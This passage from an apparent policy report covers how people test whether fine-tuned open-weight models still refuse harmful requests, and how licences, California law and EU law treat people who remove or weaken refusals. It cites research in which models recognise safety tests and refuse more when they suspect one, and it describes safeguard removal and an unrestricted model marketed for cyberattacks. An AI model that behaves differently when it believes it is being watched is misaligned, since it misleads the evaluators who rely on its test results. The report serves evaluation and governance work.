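The record should include the exact version of each model, any background instructions, the temperature, the number of tries, the maximum answer length and the version of the grader. The length limit is easy to overlook. In one test by Nikkumbh and colleagues, 35.5% of the original model's Korean answers hit the limit, compared with 3.5% to 6.5% after fine-tuning. The original might have looked safer only because the limit cut off its answers before they became harmful. Because the researchers had recorded how many answers were incomplete, they were able to generate the answers again without that problem, and they got the same result.

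### Check whether the model recognises the test

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found that open reasoning models mentioned being tested in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. In Olmo 3 the rate was similar after SFT and DPO but much higher after reinforcement learning. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models are better at detecting tests.

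Recognising a safety test can change how often a model refuses. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, told four open-weight models that they were in a formal safety test. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 13.8 percentage points on average across six languages, and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9. Models may react differently when they suspect a test without being told. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on such suspicions as mixed. It also cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on documents about test design made models score as safer, even though they never mentioned a test. A modifier whose data include such documents therefore has reason to doubt an improvement in safety scores.

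To make the test realistic, the modifier can use the product's real system prompt and write requests the way its users do. The modifier can then repeat the test with an added sentence saying that it is a safety evaluation. If the model refuses much more often the second time, the first result is the better guide to ordinary use. If it doesn't, detecting a test may not affect its behaviour, or it may have detected a test both times.

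### An invented example

Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model on its support emails, then sends it 300 direct harmful requests and 300 reworded ones. People grade one answer to each. The model fails on none of the direct requests, but that doesn't prove a failure rate of zero. With a true rate r, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when

$$r=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

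If a modified model refuses all of about 300 harmful test requests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests, so a bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests.

The fine-tuned model fails on 45 of the 300 reworded requests, or 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 19%. The original model failed on 12. The firm compares the two models' results on each request using McNemar's test, and finds 36 new failures and 3 requests that failed before but now pass. If fine-tuning had no effect, these 39 changes should split about evenly, and a split of 36 to 3 would almost never happen by chance. If the 300 rewordings were ten versions each of only 30 requests, the interval should be wider because they would carry less information.

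If the firm had used a single test set that was 90% direct requests, it would have reported 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 15%, or 1.5%. That figure is correct for the mixture but doesn't show the 15% rate on the other requests, so each form of request needs its own result.

Repeated attempts change the picture again. If a request has a 2% chance of failing on each try, the chance of at least one failure in 50 independent tries is

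$$1-(1-0.02)^{50}\approx 0.64$$

An average failure rate of 2% could also mean that one request in 50 always fails and the others never do, in which case repeating a request would not change the result. Only repeated sampling of the same requests can distinguish the two cases. The perfect score on direct requests does not rule out a 1% chance of failure per try, which would give about a 39% chance of at least one failure over 50 independent tries.

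### What public benchmarks cover

No public benchmark covers all the shifts a modifier might need to test.

| Benchmark | What it varies | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (2024) | Type of harm, in 400 requests; testers add their own attacks | None |
| StrongREJECT (2024) | Type of harm; testers can add disguised wording | None |
| XSTest (2024) | Purpose, with 200 unsafe requests that contrast with safe ones | 250 |
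| MultiJail (2024) | Language, with the same requests in ten languages | None |
| SORRY-Bench (2025) | 44 types of harm; the full version adds writing styles and persuasion | None |
| SSP-Bench (2026) | New requests each time it runs | Yes, in a separate test |
| Pairs from *Safety for Whom?* (2026) | Purpose, within political persuasion | 1,539 |

A modifier could use SORRY-Bench and its rewordings to test refusal across subjects and wordings, MultiJail to test it across languages, and XSTest to check for over-refusal. None of these covers long tasks with tools, for which AgentHarm is a better starting point. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also offers ReliableBench, a selection of HarmBench requests whose answers are easier to grade. Its scores should be more trustworthy, but it leaves out the ambiguous cases.

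Averaging benchmarks that measure different things can produce a meaningless score. Deniz and colleagues found that a ranking of models based on nine fixed safety tests had almost no correlation (−0.016) with a ranking based on new harmful prompts. Two of the nine tests measured offensive language instead of refusal. Without those two, the correlation rose to 0.670.

### What a pass can show

If the model fails the test, the modifier can try to repair it and test again. Nikkumbh and colleagues added 47 of the original model's refusals to the training data, with five copies of each. In two runs, 6.2% of Korean answers were flagged, compared with 15.5% and 18.9% without the refusals. Over-refusal in English was about 15%, up from 9.6% in the original model. Nobody has checked the repaired model's answers by hand. The second test should use new requests, in case the repair works only on the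 first set.

Passing a refusal test supports a claim about the forms of request, languages and settings tested, such as "on 300 reworded requests in Korean, the model failed no more often than the original". It is weak evidence of how the model will respond to forms of request that nobody tried. The result also applies only to the weights tested, and a determined user who downloads them can retrain the model to comply with harmful requests, however well it scored.

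## What do licences require of people who modify and redistribute open weights?

A modifier may also have obligations to the upstream developer under the weights' licence. A licence gives permission to copy, change and share a work, usually on conditions. Many developers release open weights under software licences written decades ago, which have no conditions about how a model behaves.

### Five points of comparison

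Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people do almost anything with a work if they keep the legal notices. Other licences add behavioural-use clauses, which forbid certain uses of a model, such as making weapons. These clauses usually also require recipients to pass the same terms on. Developers often call the list of forbidden uses an acceptable use policy. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, and Google wrote its own terms for Gemma. BigScience, a research collaboration, published OpenRAIL-M (RAIL stands for "responsible AI licence") in 2022 for any developer to use.

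The table compares the main terms, using Llama 4 and Gemma 3 as examples because Meta and Google have changed their terms between generations.

| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 | Gemma 3 | OpenRAIL-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May a modifier remove refusal? | Yes | Yes | Not intentionally | Unclear, but attempts to override safety filters are a forbidden use | Yes, but the forbidden uses still apply |
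| What must a redistributor pass on? | The copyright and permission notices | The licence and existing notices | The licence, including the use policy | The terms, with binding use restrictions | The licence, with binding use restrictions |
| Must a modifier state changes? | No | Yes, in changed files | No, but the new model's name must start with "Llama" | Yes, in changed files | Yes, in changed files |
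| Who bears liability? | The licensor disclaims it | The licensor disclaims it | Meta disclaims it, and users must cover claims against Meta that arise from their use | Google disclaims it | The licensor disclaims it, and users answer for the output |
| Can the licensor end the permission? | No express right to do so | Only patent rights, if the recipient brings a patent claim over the work | Yes, for breach | Yes, for breach | It may restrict use that breaches the terms |

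OpenRAIL-M restricts how people use a model, and Llama 4's policy also restricts how they modify it. Suppose a moderation team removes a model's refusals so that it can generate examples of abuse for training a filter. The team probably complies with OpenRAIL-M as long as its use is not on the forbidden list, but removing the safeguard breaches Llama 4's policy even if no harm results.

Accidental loss of refusal probably breaches none of the five licences. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its support emails has not intentionally removed anything. Three of the licences would require the firm to mark the changed files, but users cannot tell from that notice whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

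The liability terms divide risk only between the people who accept the licence. Someone harmed by a model usually hasn't accepted it, so their claim depends on legislation and the courts.

### What popular models come with

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 85.0% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. Permissive licences covered 61.4% of the models, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. These licences do not stop anyone from removing a model's refusal behaviour or sharing the result.

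The 21.2% figure excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Including them would raise the share to about 40%. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' licences and documentation do not mention it. Chae and colleagues had good reason to exclude the models, because a person who downloads Qwen under Apache 2.0 has no obvious way to learn that the policy exists.

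Some models come under more than one licence. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has released distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of a larger one. According to Chae and colleagues, these come under both an MIT licence and the licence of the model each was built from. Someone who reads only the MIT licence could miss a use restriction that still applies.

Most of what a modifier learns about a model comes from its model card, the page that describes what the model is and how well it works. Nearly all the models in the sample had one, and 75.2% had some safety information. That figure appears to come from a keyword search, so a vague warning may have been enough to count. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections warned of harmful content without explaining how anyone had tested for it, which failures occurred, or under what conditions safety got worse.

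Model cards rarely disclosed which other models had supplied training data or feedback, so a modifier may not know where a model's style of refusing came from. The cards also seldom give a usable baseline for judging whether fine-tuning has weakened refusal.

The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the model cards covered, but the developer mattered a good deal. Meta's and Google's cards contained far more safety-related terms than Qwen's.

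Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list each model's source models, how its developer trained it to be safe, and how it behaved under realistic misuse. They also propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for models, with an acceptable use policy. They accept that developers could still report selectively, and suggest outside audits as a partial check.

### How terms get lost

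Even good licence terms help only if redistributors pass them on with the weights. Suppose a modifier fine-tunes a Llama model and uploads it with an MIT label. Another person converts the files to a format for laptops and copies the label. A third person downloads that version and doesn't see Meta's use policy. The MIT label is wrong, because the modifier could not grant more permission than Meta had given, but the third person has no reason to doubt it.

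Small losses add up along such a chain. If each redistributor independently keeps the terms with probability p, the chance that they survive k handovers is

$$P(\text{terms survive})=p^k$$

If each handover had an invented 90% chance of preserving the licence terms, the terms would survive five handovers only 59% of the time. Chae and colleagues describe the same problem with safety information, which becomes detached from later versions of a model. Their sample covers popular models on a single day, so it cannot measure how often terms disappear between a model and its derivatives.

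They suggest machine-readable records of a model's origins, cryptographic signatures on model cards, and tools on hosting sites that preserve both when a model is fine-tuned or redistributed. A signature would let a recipient check that nobody had altered the original card. It would not make a redistributor attach the card, so the hosting site would have to ask for it.

### Can an upstream developer enforce the terms?

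Software licences rest mainly on copyright. Copying a protected work without permission is infringement, so someone who breaks a licence's conditions can be sued even if they never signed anything. Chae and colleagues cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 US appeals court ruling, as support for the view that open-source licences work this way.

It is doubtful whether the same reasoning applies to weights. US copyright protects works by human authors, and an optimisation algorithm sets the numbers in a model. There is no settled precedent, but Chae and colleagues think weights are less likely than source code to qualify for copyright. If weights do not qualify, a person who copies them needs no permission from the developer, and breaking the licence is not copyright infringement. The licence might still protect the accompanying code, but a modifier can often run the weights with other software.

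The developer could then rely on contract, which generally binds only people who have agreed to it. Clicking "accept" to download Llama from Meta probably counts as agreement, but downloading a relabelled copy from a stranger probably doesn't. US courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that a website only links to, unless the user knew or should have known about them. This is a particular problem for policies like Qwen's, which the model card doesn't even link to.

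One person who fails to pass the terms on can break the chain of contracts. If the first modifier does this, Meta might still have a claim against them, but it may struggle to show a financial loss, and winning would not remove the copies that other people already have.

An acceptable use policy can also conflict with the permissive licence it accompanies. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights, and none of its conditions for redistribution concerns how people use the work. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence often overrides a separate policy. A developer who wants enforceable restrictions should therefore put them in the licence and not call the result plain Apache 2.0.

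Detecting violations is probably the hardest part of enforcing these licences. The upstream developer can't see what a modifier runs on private hardware. Public copies are easier to find, but Hugging Face alone hosted more than 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to AI Forensics (2026). Automated searches can find a model if the uploader discloses in its description that its refusals were removed. Otherwise, someone would have to download and test the model.

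Chae and colleagues respond that licences can be useful without many lawsuits. They suggest requiring people to acknowledge the safety terms before downloading a model, letting users report violations, giving careful developers more visibility, and having hosts remove models linked to repeated misuse. The acknowledgement would also strengthen a later contract claim by providing evidence that the recipient knew the terms. These measures would not stop a determined attacker, but they could influence companies that care about their reputation and want to avoid legal trouble.

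### Safety checks as a licence condition

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They proposed that licences require anyone who fine-tunes a model to test its safety before using it. This requirement is aimed at people who weaken safeguards unintentionally, whom a ban on removing safeguards would miss.

A licence condition could set a pass mark on a public test, but modifiers could then train on the test. It would be better to require them to publish test results from before and after the modification, and to list the languages and settings tested. Later recipients could then see what had changed and what had not been tested.

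A hosting site could check that a report was present much more easily than it could judge whether a model was safe. But like any other licence term, a condition requiring a report could not apply to copies already released under MIT or Apache 2.0, and a person who deliberately removed a model's refusals would have little reason to comply. It would also add work for hobbyists and small research groups, so more people would probably comply with a short standard test than a thorough one.

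### California's AI Transparency Act

California already ties the licensing of AI systems to a technical feature unrelated to refusal. Its AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative AI to put a hidden, machine-readable mark in the images, video and audio their systems produce. The mark contains the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the act does not cover generated text. Removing every refusal from a text-only model would therefore not breach it.

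The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* applied to systems with more than a million monthly users when it took effect on 2 August 2026. A provider that licensed its system to someone else had to require by contract that the licensee keep the system able to add the mark the act required. If the provider knew that a licensee had disabled this ability, it had to "revoke the license within 96 hours" of discovering this. The licensee then had to stop using the system.

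By then, the legislature was already working on an amendment, SB 1000. The June draft removed the user threshold and cut the deadline to 72 hours, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). The draft also limited the duty to "identifiable" licensees and made clear that providers did not have to monitor what licensees did.

GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected to the revocation rule. Open-source licences are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable so that people can build on a work without fear of losing it. A developer who had released a model under such a licence could not withdraw one user's permission, even if California required it. The coalition also argued that revocation was unnecessary because the act already applied directly to people who modify and deploy AI systems. It wanted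 the act to require only a notice in the documentation.

Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, rejected this on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software. Kühn wrote that the MIT licence is irrevocable but lets a distributor add terms, so a company could include a termination clause from the start. The GPL, a licence that requires people to share modified versions under the same terms, already ends when someone violates it. It also requires distributors to stop distributing the work if a law makes compliance with the licence impossible. Kühn also argued that the dispute was moot because no widely used generative AI system is truly free software.

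Added terms can work for future releases, but they do not affect weights that people already hold under plain MIT. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that lasting permission lets developers build on a work even if its creator changes course, and a model with a termination clause lacks that permission. The GPL may avoid a legal contradiction by stopping distribution, but the coalition feared a similar outcome. The issue is not moot, because developers put permissive licences on weights whether or not the whole system meets the definition of free software. However, the coalition did not name a model that the rule had kept from release.

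SB 1000 took effect when the governor signed it on 30 September. The table shows how the duties changed, based on the enacted text published by CalMatters (2026).

| | Original act | June 2026 draft | SB 1000 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | More than a million monthly users | Any system publicly accessible in California | Any system publicly accessible in California |
| Provider's duty when licensing | Require by contract that the licensee keep the mark | Make compliance and a right to terminate part of the licence | Notify the licensee of its duties |
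| Provider's duty on learning of a breach | Revoke within 96 hours | Terminate within 72 hours | Terminate or send a notice within 72 hours |
| Licensee's duty | Stop using the system after revocation | Stop using or sharing it after termination | After a notice, fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and report back within 96 hours |

The enacted law keeps the 96-hour deadline but now applies it to the licensee. If the licensee does not report back, or reports that it has neither fixed the system nor stopped using and sharing it, the provider must notify the state's attorney general. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) confirms that providers still have no duty to investigate their licensees.

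SB 1000 does not exempt open licences, but it lets providers send a notice instead, which largely answers the coalition's objection. A developer who released weights under the MIT licence can notify the licensee and leave the licence as it is. The licensee's duty to fix the system or stop using it then comes from the statute. This makes the duty stronger than any of the licence terms above, because it does not depend on whether copyright protects weights or whether the licensee agreed to a contract. But its reach is narrow, because the provider has to know who the licensee is and what the licensee did, and most people who download open weights are anonymous.

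Removing the threshold also extended the law to people who never thought of themselves as providers. The Build, a technical blog, argued in August that anyone who publishes a fine-tuned image model that Californians can download has produced a publicly accessible system. The enacted definition supports that reading. That person would have to supply the mark and a way to check for it, although the law allows a link to someone else's tool. A violation carries a civil penalty of $5,000, and for providers each day counts as a separate violation.

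SB 1000 requires a mark that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but only to the extent technically feasible. The Build points out that a recipient could disable the part of an open-weight system that adds the mark. Refusal training has the same weakness, because someone with the weights can remove it. If courts accept that a lasting mark is not feasible for open weights, the requirement may have little effect on them. If courts disagree, publishing such models in California could become very difficult.

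A legislature could copy this notice procedure for refusal, but it would need a different trigger. An inspector can check whether an image generator adds a mark by generating a few images and running them through the checking tool. Refusal has no equally simple check, so the legislature would have to specify a test and decide how large a drop in refusals counts as a breach.

### What hosting sites allow

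Hosting sites can act where upstream developers cannot, because they control a model's download page. From 1 January 2027, California will prohibit them from knowingly offering generative AI systems that do not add the required mark. The Build expects cautious hosts to use blanket filters or block Californian users, since checking millions of models individually would be expensive. Because the ban applies only to hosts that knowingly offer such systems, they have some protection but also a reason to avoid checking models too closely.

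Hosts still rely on their own rules for models without refusals. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker notes that a model with its safeguards removed was not necessarily designed for those purposes. The policy can therefore allow a general model that answers every request, including those for malicious code.

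In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyberattacks. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered several other unrestricted models, including another version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. Models that other uploaders marketed for offensive use were also still available. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

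The removed model's name made its purpose unusually plain, which may explain the decision, but some of the models that stayed were almost as open about theirs. If a host judges models mainly by their marketing, an uploader can keep the same weights online by choosing a vaguer name. GitHub's rules for tools that produce synthetic media are harder to avoid this way because, according to its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, the company also considers how a project is configured, what its documentation contains, which sites it links to and what support its maintainers give.

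Hugging Face had already faced a similar complaint. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the site had removed models that imitated the Chinese president's singing but kept equivalent models of Joe Biden. A co-founder justified one removal partly by citing the terms of separate software that the model depended on. A host can thus enforce an upstream developer's terms without settling whether anyone has copyright in the weights. The drawback of leaving enforcement to a host, as this case shows, is that it does not have to treat similar models alike.

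If a host published its reasons for each removal, people could more easily tell whether it applies its rules consistently, and modifiers could see what they may upload.

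## When does EU law hold the modifier responsible?

Two EU laws matter most to people who modify models. The AI Act imposes duties on those who put certain AI models and systems on the market, and regulators can fine them for neglecting those duties even if no harm has occurred. The Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer. A modifier can be covered by one law but not the other.

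### Providers and the open-source exemption

The AI Act places its duties for models mainly on providers. A provider is anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market, and the rule also covers developers outside the EU. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

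Providers must document the model for regulators, inform firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the two documentation duties, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a data summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk or models that the provider charges for.

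The licence must also let people use, change and share the model freely. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Commission accepts safety terms that reasonably restrict use in dangerous fields. Llama 4's ban on intentionally removing safeguards restricts how people change the model, and it is doubtful whether the Commission's exception covers that. A developer whose licence forbids removing the model's refusal behaviour could therefore lose the exemption.

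### The one-third rule

The act does not define when fine-tuning turns a modifier into a provider. The Commission tried to fill this gap with guidelines published on 18 July 2025. They do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains.

Under the guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, a modifier becomes a provider only after "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission expects such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The modifier's duties cover only the modification, so it must document its changes and the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the stricter safety duties.

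Modifiers often can't find out how much computing the original model took. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives fallback thresholds of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. It is unclear whether a modifier must add up several small changes made over time. Orrick advises keeping a running total.

Orrick infers from the guidelines that the original provider remains responsible for the modified model when another party's modification falls below the threshold. An open-weight developer can hardly meet that responsibility, because it usually doesn't know who has changed its model or how.

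A modifier who releases the model under their own name or trademark may be an exception. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, also argue that branding should make someone a provider, by analogy with the act's rule for high-risk systems. They would exempt a person who uses an invented name that does not suggest a stake in the model's development.

### What a compute threshold misses

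Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If the original model took 10²⁵ operations, the one-third line is at about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on a million tokens takes about

$$6\times(7\times10^{10})\times10^{6}=4.2\times10^{17}$$

operations, some eight million times less. To cross the line, the modifier would need about 7.9 trillion tokens. Even the lower fallback threshold would take about 79 billion.

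Removing refusal from some models takes far fewer than a million tokens. Ten examples were enough to remove much of it from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The edit to GLM-5.3 took much more compute, about 2,200 GPU-hours. Assuming each GPU performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would be about 8 × 10²¹ operations, which is still about a quarter of the lower fallback.

The Commission argues that the threshold supports innovation and spares most developers an excessive burden. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify existing models, and that those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened". The threshold also gives modifiers certainty, because they can do the calculation above in a minute. Measuring a change in risk takes much longer, and competent testers may disagree about the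 result.

Modifiers below the threshold also escape fewer duties than it first appears. For a model without systemic risk, a provider's duties are mostly paperwork, and none of them requires the model to refuse anything. Even a modifier above the threshold could remove every refusal, document the change and still comply. The exemption matters more for models with systemic risk, because their providers have to reduce the risks.

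For those models, the guidelines' general wording might apply even where the calculation does not. Removing refusal from a model that can build working cyberattacks is arguably a significant change in systemic risk, however little computing it takes. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) stress in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the threshold is only an indication and that other changes could qualify. They also report that the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, acknowledged the threshold's limitations after a public consultation. But in its FAQ, the Commission describes the threshold as the specific condition for becoming a provider. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question, and until it does, the Commission is unlikely to act against a modifier below the threshold.

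### Hacker and Holweg's alternative

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a check they call consequence scanning. It comes from an engineering method for ranking possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. If the scan found a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider even if the change took almost no computing. Changing weights to bypass refusal would typically qualify.

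To show why this is needed, they imagine an organisation that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech. The original provider did not make the change, and an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system under the act. If the modifier does not count as a provider, nobody has to assess or reduce the danger.

They also considered treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests show that its risks have not changed. That would fit the act's focus on risk, but they thought it would overburden firms that lack the staff or expertise to run the tests.

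Hacker and Holweg's test is well suited to deliberate removal of safeguards but less so to accidental loss. They expect well-curated industrial data to raise no major concerns, so a scan of the data's content alone would probably also pass Alpaca, the harmless dataset that weakened Llama 2's refusals. They warn, however, that even minimal fine-tuning can change behaviour unexpectedly. Testing refusals before and after fine-tuning would address this, but would bring back some of the cost they wanted to avoid.

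Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, suggests that further guidance could consider how far a modification alters a model's behaviour, and would allocate duties partly by control and foreseeability. When a modification changes a model's refusal behaviour, these two principles would assign duties to different people, because the modifier controls the change but the upstream developer can foresee that someone will make it.

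### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July 2026. It left the one-third rule in place and added a ban to which refusal training can be directly relevant. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may market an AI system intended to generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent.

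The ban also applies to a system made for other purposes if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's introductory text lists refusal training as one possible safeguard.

This approach suits modified models better than a compute threshold does. The upstream developer has to guard against misuse that takes no serious technical work. If a modifier removes the safeguards and markets the resulting system, that system can be misused without further modification, so the ban can apply to the modifier directly.

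The limits of the ban are uncertain. The regulation does not define a "significant technical modification", so it is unclear whether removing refusal counts as one. Doing so may change the weights deeply but take little skill if someone has already written the tool. The ban also applies to AI systems, and weights become a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Uploading weights alone may therefore fall outside it. The ban does not cover other harmful output, such as weapon instructions or malicious code.

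The AI Office has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, according to Endal and colleagues. About three weeks later, the Commission asked several companies for information about their safety practices. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, says the recipients reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which are all upstream developers.

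Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Endal and colleagues point out that modifiers of those models may need documents that the original provider does not yet have to produce.

### Changing a model inside a high-risk system

The rules are stricter for high-risk systems, such as those that score exams, sort job applications or assess credit. A person becomes the provider of such a system by putting their own name on it, by giving an existing system a high-risk purpose, or by substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. A modification is substantial, however little compute it uses, if it was not planned for in the original safety assessment and either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

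If an employer fine-tunes the model inside a system that sorts job applications, and the model becomes easier for applicants to manipulate, the employer could become the provider even if the tuning took a few minutes. Weaker refusal alone would not make the employer the provider unless the system relied on refusal to meet one of the act's requirements, such as cybersecurity.

Changing only a system's purpose can be enough to make someone its provider. Hacker and Holweg argue that a personnel department using ChatGPT to screen a few candidates becomes a provider, even if people check the results.

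The Digital Omnibus also revised what happens after responsibility shifts. The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must give the new provider technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This information and access could give a modifier the baseline it needs to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. However, the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

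These rules do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, partly because technical standards were missing. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

### The Product Liability Directive

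Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI, counts as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless. The injured person has to prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and the loss of their data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive does not cover money lost by an AI agent. It also does not cover discrimination or defamation. Victims of many of the harms people fear from modified models, such as fraud and attacks on companies, would therefore have no claim under the directive.

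The Product Liability Directive makes proof easier for claimants. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The one-third rule could indirectly weaken some claims, because a modifier who isn't a provider under that rule has no provider's duties to breach.

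Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want "substantial" to mean the same here as in the AI Act, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. This would be simpler for businesses, but if courts also adopted the Commission's threshold, nearly everyone who removes a model's refusals would escape the rule, contrary to what Hacker and Holweg intend.

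Courts do not have to do so, since the European Commission limits its guidelines to the AI Act. Where safety legislation sets no threshold, the directive has a separate test. The change must increase the risk or create a new hazard, and it must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.

Removing refusal clearly increases the risk, but the change may not count as unforeseen. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI deliberately trained a version of it to be dangerous as a test, so a modifier could argue that the company had foreseen such changes. It would be strange if a developer's careful testing protected the person who removed the safeguards, and courts may well interpret "unforeseen" to avoid that result.

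The new manufacturer is not liable for a defect in a part that the modification did not affect. To decide who caused a harmful answer, Hacker and Holweg would compare the original model with the modified one. In the invented example above, the firm's modified support model failed on 45 reworded requests, and 36 of those failures were new. Fine-tuning thus accounts for 80% of the failures in that test, but we cannot tell from that figure who caused a particular injury. Finding out would require rerunning the request that led to the injury many times on both models. If both the original model and the modification contributed, the victim may be able to claim the full amount from either party.

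Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects, but the volunteer who wrote it is not.

### A free upload, a paid service and an accident

Suppose a hobbyist removes refusal from an open-weight model and uploads the new weights for free. Under the one-third rule, the hobbyist doesn't have a provider's duties under the AI Act, unless releasing the model under their own name is enough to make them a provider. If so, and if the model has systemic risk, they would owe safety duties that they could hardly meet with a model designed never to refuse.

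The Product Liability Directive probably does not apply because the upload is not commercial. Charging for downloads would change this. A victim could still sue for carelessness under national law, but would have to identify the uploader and show that the attacker used that copy of the model.

A company that sells online access to a model without refusals is acting commercially, even if it got the weights for free. If it sells the product under its own name, it counts as the manufacturer, regardless of who removed the refusals. ActuIA reaches the same conclusion about firms that sell AI agents under their own brand.

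The company might argue that nobody could expect the model to refuse, because it openly advertised the model as unrestricted. That argument is stronger against a paying customer than against a stranger whom the customer injures. The test under the directive is the safety that the public at large can expect, and the stranger never saw the advertisement. The manufacturer also remains fully liable to the victim when a defect and another person's act together cause the injury. But if the customer used the model to break into a business, the business could not recover its losses under the directive.

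Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model on its support emails and offers it to consumers as a chatbot. Nobody notices that the model now refuses less reliably. A teenager asks the chatbot about a dangerous stunt, gets instructions that the original model would have refused to give, and is badly hurt. The firm used far too little computing power to become a provider of the model under the AI Act, and a consequence scan might have found nothing wrong with the emails.

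Under the directive, however, the firm can be liable as the chatbot's manufacturer, and its good intentions are no defence. Manufacturers can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would be weak here, because Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. If the original model also gave the instructions when tested, the firm would have a better defence, since its fine-tuning may not have caused the defect. But it might still be liable for the whole chatbot because it sold the product under its own name.

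The firm that accidentally weakened refusal therefore risks liability without fault, while the hobbyist who deliberately removed it probably does not. The directive is meant to make commercial suppliers bear the cost of injuries, partly because they can test and insure their products, rather than to punish bad intentions.

### National law and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

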